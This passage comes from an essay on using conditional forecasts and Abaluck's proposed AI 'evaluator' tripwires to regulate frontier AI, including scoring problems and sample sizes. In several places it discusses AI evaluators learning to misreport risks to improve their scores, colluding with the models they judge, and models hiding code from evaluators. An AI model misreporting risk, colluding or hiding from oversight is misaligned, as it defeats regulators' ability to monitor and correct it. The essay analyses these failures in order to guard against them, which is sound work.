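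The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, uses similar scenarios. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a group of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organizations who make forecasts every month. (This is the panel whose predicted votes the Forecasting Research Institute misreported as a probability in 2025.) Its ninth wave, from May and June 2026, covered major risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these median expert forecasts, where a catastrophe means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years:

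| | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The experts' forecast for slow progress averages over all the ways it might come about. Progress could be slow because the research got harder, because investors lost money or because governments intervened, and the risk might be different in each case. If one country paused alone, for example, its companies would slow down while their foreign rivals kept going. Forced slowdowns may be a small part of the average, so the first three rows don't necessarily measure the benefit of slowing AI down.

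The FBI should publish its cybercrime figure for 2026 next year, but the cybercrime forecasts can't be scored until the end of 2030, when we will know whether to compare that figure with $25 billion or $31 billion.

The eighth wave included forecasts conditional on the arrival of artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that it exists. If they do, the median date is 2050. None of the highlights from either wave compares an outcome with and without a policy. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* had suggested such comparisons, asking for conditional forecasts about specific ways to reduce the risks.

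The ninth wave did ask whether the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave this a 50% chance. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute decided that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released both models. The operator of a market conditional on such a restriction would have had to decide the same question to know which bets to refund.

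### Conditions too vague to check

A larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compares action with inaction but doesn't specify the action. In it, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk and, for the ones they knew about, estimated the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave one estimate for "business as usual" and another for a world where governments and organizations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. With those efforts, the average estimate fell from about 22% to 12% for dangerous AI capabilities, from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 17% to 7% for competition between developers.

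The researchers kept the description short on purpose and admit that experts may have imagined different policies. The wording also partly determines the answer, since an effort that didn't reduce the risk could hardly be cost-effective. It's therefore unsurprising that the estimates fell for all 24 risks. In 2030 it may be impossible to tell which of the two scenarios happened, in which case neither forecast can be scored. The survey is more useful as a record of which risks experts think can be reduced, though the researchers caution that the largest risks had the most room to fall.

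*USG Role in Advanced AI Development* states its condition more clearly but gives no forecast for an alternative. If a project led by the American government is the first to develop AI of a specified advanced level, the paper's forecasters see a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency will control the project. That estimate could help someone plan such a project, but not choose between a public and a private one.

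Simulations can compare many policies. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) takes written scenarios of harm from AI and rewrites each as if a set of policies were in force. It then measures how much less serious the harm becomes, giving severity a weight of 65% and magnitude 35%. Experts judge the costs and can rule out policies that aren't viable. The method may help officials find policies worth a closer look, but its scores measure changes in written scenarios, so they can't be checked later against a law's actual effects.

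### A bill with a name

Prediction markets have sometimes used real bills as conditions. Manifold's *Will SB 1047 become law?* combined a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models with the question of whether Meta would open-source its Llama 4 model. Traders priced all four combinations. Dividing the prices, as in the Iowa market, gives the chance of an open-source Llama 4 in each branch at two different times:

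| | Bill becomes law | Bill doesn't become law |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier prices | 4 / (4 + 4) = 50% | 71 / (71 + 21) = 77% |
| Later prices | 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.6) = 50% | 93 / (93 + 6) = 94% |

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The forecast of an open-source release if the bill became law stayed at 50%, while traders became surer that Meta would make one without the law. Taken at face value, the prices therefore imply that the law would have made a release 27 points less likely, and later 44 points less likely. In the later prices, for which Manifold lists only 17 traders, the two contracts that required the bill to become law were priced at 0.6% each, so traders could gain almost nothing by correcting either.

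Manifold also lists a question on whether AI would cause $500 million in damage by the end of 2026 if the same bill became law. The bill was vetoed, so the condition failed. No conditional question about export controls, licensing or a pause in AI development appears to have resolved in a way that tested the policy's effects.

### Use by officials

*About FRI* lists conditional policy forecasts among the Forecasting Research Institute's main kinds of work, and the institute's chief executive thinks they are often the most helpful forecasts for decision makers. The institute says it has advised senior American national security officials and that its work has informed AI companies' rules for developing more capable models. Most of the details are confidential, so outsiders can't tell which forecasts mattered or whether they led to better decisions.

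There is less public evidence that decision-makers have used these forecasts. Karger and colleagues thank people at a Congressional Budget Office seminar, which shows that staff there discussed the economic study but not that the office used it. In the best-documented case, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving started a program to fund better AI benchmarks, partly because of the institute's 2022 tournament. The relevant forecasts were about how soon AI would master the existing benchmarks, not about a policy. Metaculus designed AI Pathways for American policymakers, but its report gives no example of one who used it.

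The institute's chief executive still sees fitting conditional policy forecasts to decision makers' needs as one of the field's big challenges. Another is finding people who forecast AI well, since both experts and superforecasters have often underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve.

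## Could conditional forecasts guide decisions about AI?

Most existing forecasts about AI are not linked to any decision. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes linking them to decisions about whether companies may keep developing and releasing their most advanced models.

Under Abaluck's proposal, a government agency, or an outside body under contract to it, would build several AI forecasters, called evaluators, with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI laboratory. Each evaluator would estimate the chance of particular disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the laboratory went ahead with its plans. If the chance rose above a set level, the regulator would pause further development, and people would audit the laboratory. Work could resume once the forecast risk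 of resuming had fallen for a fixed period. Abaluck wants to act before a model shows a dangerous ability, because tests may reveal the ability only after the danger has arrived. Many other proposals would restrict a model once it shows such an ability.

Each forecast would be worded as precisely as a contract on a betting exchange. In one example, the condition is that OpenAI offers general API access to a model called GPT-7 before June 1, 2028, without enhanced safeguards against biological misuse. The outcome is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people by June 1, 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause.

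Abaluck leaves the choice of threshold to later work, but says that a 10% risk of extinction within a year would require immediate action. The regulator might use the highest of the separate risks as its headline figure. That figure could overstate the largest single risk and understate the total. Suppose there are ten independent risks of 1% each, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. The highest estimate will almost always be 1.5%, while the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6%. Adding the ten estimates would give about 10%, which is much closer to the total risk.

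### Alarms that nobody can check

If the regulator blocks GPT-7, nobody will learn whether releasing it would have led to a disaster. Only reassuring forecasts lead to releases, so only they get scored. An evaluator that puts the risk at 5% when it is really 0.1% could stop every release for years, and no outcome would show that it was wrong. The forecast also goes unscored if the warning persuades OpenAI to add the safeguards, because it was conditional on a release without them.

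Training the evaluators on their scores could make things worse by teaching them to misreport risks. Suppose the regulator blocks any release with a forecast risk above 1%, and a blocked release counts as a score of zero. If the regulator uses the Brier score, where zero is the best possible result, evaluators will learn to forecast a risk above 1% for every release. If it uses the quadratic rule, where the best possible score is 1, an evaluator that believes the risk is 2% scores zero for reporting 2% and expects about 0.96 for reporting 0.9%, so it will learn to call dangerous models safe. The regulator could avoid both problems by training evaluators only on questions that their forecasts can't influence.

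The proposal doesn't discuss the missing results for policies that aren't tried. It relies on "validation events" that happen more often than disasters, such as model releases, minor security incidents, and unreleased models' scores on future tests. Evaluators would also have to predict as well as skilled human forecasters. Until they do, the human forecasters' predictions would supplement theirs.

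Validation events are a partial answer, because the regulator can observe many of them even when it blocks a release. For example, Anthropic asked its Claude Mythos Preview model to speed up code that trains a small neural network. The model made the training about 52 times faster, compared with 4 times for a skilled human. Abaluck suggests testing whether evaluators can forecast such speedups, which are an early sign that AI might be able to improve itself.

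But an evaluator that forecasts test scores well may still forecast disasters badly. AI had matched expert virologists on a test, but it gave the novices in the Active Site trial no significant help. An evaluator has to predict from test scores how much a model would help with real tasks, and then predict from that whether it would lead to a million deaths. The regulator could check the first step by running similar trials on models it has blocked, in a secure laboratory and with harmless organisms. It could then score evaluators' forecasts of trial results for both blocked and released models.

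The wording of the condition also matters. If it doesn't rule out further review, evaluators may assume that any released model has passed an audit. Their forecasts of the risk will then be too low for a regulator who is deciding whether to order an audit, which is another case of confounding. Abaluck also concedes that officials ideally need to know how each possible regulation would change the risk. A high risk of disaster after a release shows that they should act, but not which regulation they should choose.

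### How many results would it take?

Even if the regulator allowed every release, it would learn very slowly which evaluators to trust. Suppose the true risk of a disaster after a release is 2%. One forecaster always says 2% and another always says 1%. Each disaster doubles the odds that the first forecaster is the better one, because she gave it twice the probability. Each safe release lowers those odds by about 1%. On average, the logarithm of the odds rises with each result by

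0.02 × ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0039.

The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 770 resolved questions on average. By then there will have been about 15 disasters, and there is still roughly a one in six chance that luck has put the wrong forecaster ahead.

If only one branch in ten is realized, it takes 7,700 questions to get 770 results. Suppose companies applied to release 50 advanced models a year. The regulator would need more than 15 years to tell the two forecasters apart if it allowed every release, and more than 150 if it allowed one in ten. Inverse-probability weighting would keep the scores right on average, but it wouldn't produce more results.

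The number depends on how common the event is and how far apart the forecasts are:

| True chance | Rival forecast | Results needed for odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 140 |
| 20% | 10% | 67 |
| 2% | 0.2% | 106 |
| 2% | 1% | 770 |
| 1.25% | 0.4% | 520 |

The last row uses the biosecurity experts' estimates of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic, with and without safeguards. Each year gives only one result, so confirming the higher figure would take about 520 years. A regulator could learn fairly quickly whether serious security incidents follow 20% of releases or 10%, but it would still need to know how often such incidents turn into disasters.

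An evaluator's good record on other questions is some reason to trust its conditional forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. An evaluator might likewise be accurate about interest rates but unreliable about epidemics.

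AI can now supply forecasting questions in large numbers. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions and settle them a few months later. An expert checked 100 of the answers and found four wrong, including one that recorded an event that hadn't happened. That accuracy is good enough for most purposes, but not for rare events. If the true risk is 1% and the agents wrongly record an event in another 1% of cases, a forecaster who says 2% will look right. People would certainly check a report of a million deaths, but they are less likely to check thousands of reports of minor incidents.

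### Which decisions about AI can be tested?

Regulators and companies make many smaller decisions repeatedly, and could leave some of those to chance without much risk:

| Decision | Could chance settle some cases? | When would useful results arrive? |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI products to audit | Yes | Within months |
| Which safety research to fund | Yes, among proposals near the cutoff | In a year or two |
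| Whether to require a new safety test | Yes, by starting with a random half of products | Within months for common incidents |
| How fast to widen access to a model | Yes, by drawing lots for early access | Within weeks for common misuse |
| Whether to publish a powerful model for anyone to download | No, because nobody can recall the copies | Possibly after years |
| Whether to impose a moratorium | No | Possibly after years |
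| Whether to sign a treaty | No | Possibly after decades |

Suppose an agency can audit 20 of 200 products. It could audit the 15 that forecasters consider most likely to have a serious fault, and draw 5 more at random from the other 185. Each of those 185 has a 2.7% chance of an audit, so the agency would multiply payments for forecasts about the five by 37. Holzmeister and colleagues used the same design to choose which experiments to repeat. The agency gives up five audits of products that seemed more likely to be faulty, but it finds out whether forecasters are overlooking faults in the rest. It would need skilled staff. The think tank IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing center, at least $84 million a year.

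A staged rollout can produce far more data, because every customer provides a result. Suppose a company offers a new model to a random half of its two million customers and leaves the rest with the old one. If it catches 200 customers attempting cyberattacks with the new model and 100 with the old one, the difference of 100 is far larger than the roughly 17 that chance would typically produce. Forecasts of both numbers can be scored within weeks. But a rollout can't measure harm that takes a year of preparation, and an attack by a customer with early access may also hurt people who don't have the new model.

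Governments can't assign a treaty to half the world at random, but they could test parts of one. Before signing a treaty to limit AI training, for example, they could hide computing equipment at randomly chosen sites and ask forecasters whether inspectors would find it. That would help show whether countries could enforce the treaty, though not whether it would make a catastrophe less likely. To judge the treaty as a whole, they would have to rely on experts' recommendations, or on teams that predict each other's answers.

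### People with a stake, and companies with secrets

Abaluck suggests that laboratories also run internal prediction markets and give employees money that they must use to trade. Employees know a lot, but many of them have reason to hide it. Suppose an employee owns $2 million in company shares, and a pause would cut the share price by a fifth. If her honest forecast makes a pause one percentage point more likely, it costs her $4,000 on average, which is probably more than she could win in the market. Questions about facts with less influence on regulation, such as a model's next test score, would work better, though she may have a stake in those too.

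The usual reply to worries about manipulation in public markets is that manipulators lose money to traders who know better. That reply is weaker when the condition is unlikely, because the trades will probably be refunded. Better records may help a little. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that exchanges must collect data on traders' identities under a new rule of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States. The new reporting system starts on January 29, 2027, and should make it easier to notice an AI company betting on its own regulation, at least on exchanges that the CFTC oversees.

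AI evaluators might collude with the models they judge, even though they own no shares. Abaluck would use evaluators from different developers, hide their identities from the labs, and treat any detected communication between evaluators and models as an emergency. Companies that deliberately hid information would face penalties as severe as criminal charges. Abaluck admits that a model may still hide code from evaluators, and thinks the evaluators should allow for this in their forecasts.

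Evaluators inside the laboratories would have access to information that public traders lack. They would also create a security problem, because a Claude model with access to OpenAI's code might help Anthropic copy it. Abaluck would therefore run the evaluators without any outgoing network connection and let them release only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. Even a probability can reveal confidential information. If the forecast chance of self-improving AI at one laboratory suddenly doubled, competitors would guess that it had made a breakthrough. The regulator could publish only a combined figure for all laboratories, but that would make it harder for outsiders to check any one evaluator.

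The alternative is to make more of the information public. IFP recommends that companies share information about trends and risks in the automation of AI research, and that Congress require them to be open about how they manage those risks. This would help both human and AI forecasters, although companies would presumably still keep their most valuable findings secret.

### Choosing a goal and waiting for it

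A decision market needs a measure of success, and people disagree about what AI policy should achieve. Even a goal everyone shares can be impossible to measure. At a June 2026 conference described by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), the former homeland security official Juliette Kayyem said that success in a disaster means reducing the deaths from, say, 100,000 to 4,000. Officials can count the 4,000 deaths afterwards, but they have to estimate the 96,000 they prevented.

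The best reply is to forecast several outcomes and let officials weigh them. Ezra Karger, who runs research at the Forecasting Research Institute, argued on the same panel that forecasters should start from questions policymakers care about. Kayyem wants forecasts to inform decisions and people to remain responsible for those decisions. That seems wise for AI, since no single number measures both its benefits and its dangers. But officials may then act on reasons forecasters can't see, so sponsors would have to guard against confounding.

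Many of the most important effects would also take decades to appear. Someone who leaves $100 in a market for 20 years gives up $119 in interest if she could have earned 4% a year elsewhere. An exchange could pay her interest, and AI evaluators don't need any. But a forecast made today may concern safeguards for models that nobody will be using in five years. Abaluck's 12-month limit avoids much of this problem but leaves out slow harms, such as people gradually losing control of important decisions to AI systems.

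### The law in late 2026

American law on prediction markets is unsettled. Rich (2026), in *Prediction markets for the future*, explains that opponents regard the markets as gambling, which the states regulate, while supporters want the CFTC alone to oversee them. In October 2026 the CFTC proposed rules to establish its "exclusive jurisdiction", according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*.

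On December 4 the CFTC also approved a final rule on how it will judge contracts about terrorism, war, gaming or unlawful acts. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) says the rule takes effect 60 days after publication. A contract on whether somebody will use GPT-7 in a biological attack could well fall under it. A contract on whether Congress will pass a licensing law, or on a model's test score, seems less likely to.

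However, sponsors can get conditional forecasts without a public exchange. They can pay a panel of experts, hold a contest with prizes, or, as Abaluck proposes, use AI evaluators. The law is therefore a bigger obstacle to governing AI by decision markets than to using conditional forecasts as advice.

### What AI forecasters change

In June 2026, Abaluck judged the best AI models to be about as good at forecasting as the median member of the public, and worse than superforecasters. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test. The superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the comparison depends on an extrapolation. Good Judgment objects to this in *Not So Fast*, though it sells superforecasters'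 services.

More recently, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared people and AI systems that forecast the same questions in the same season. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be luck. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a public tournament.

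These results may overstate how well AI would guide policy. For questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the forecasters with enough results had beaten that price by more than luck could explain. A question about an untried AI law will often have no market price to start from.

About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the idea. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that experts think current models are still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, and that the institute expects better measurements within months.

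The clearest advantage of AI forecasters is that they can answer a huge number of questions cheaply. Measuring ten confounders would take thousands of markets, most of them void, but Alexander points out that an AI system could forecast every combination for a modest fee. That doesn't solve the scoring problem, because at most one of those combinations will happen for any one decision.

When forecasts take little effort to produce, it is also easy to check them for contradictions, as Karger and colleagues did by comparing economists' overall forecasts with their conditional ones. A regulator could run thousands of these checks on an evaluator before any outcome is known. According to FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the documentation for a commercial service, the service forecasts both branches together to keep them coherent. This makes the product more usable, but it also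 makes coherence weaker evidence of good judgment, because FutureSearch designed the software to produce it.

Training can also help. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 52,000 questions that AI had written from news articles. The model then matched much larger commercial models, and its long-term predictions became more consistent. A small model like this could run on a laboratory's own computers, making it easier to keep the laboratory's code from a competitor. But its training questions came from reported events, which don't show what would have happened under a law that nobody passed.

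Using more evaluators helps less if they make the same mistakes. Averaging ten equally good forecasters with independent errors reduces the typical error to 32% of a single forecaster's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten reduces it only to 74%, and averaging a thousand to 71%. In Bosse and colleagues' work, two copies of an AI agent with identical instructions disagreed on 70 of the 1,499 answers, while a copy with different instructions disagreed with each of them on 100 or more. So varying the instructions makes the answers somewhat more independent, and using models from different developers may help more. The forecasters' quality also matters. In Wilson's comparison, a team of all 274 AI forecasters trailed the professionals by 12 points.

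Underestimating AI progress is an especially worrying shared mistake for a tripwire. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have both made it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI solved one by November. Evaluators with the same bias would agree with one another and raise the alarm too late. A regulator could look for this bias by separately scoring their forecasts of what new models can do, since it can test a model's abilities even after blocking its release.
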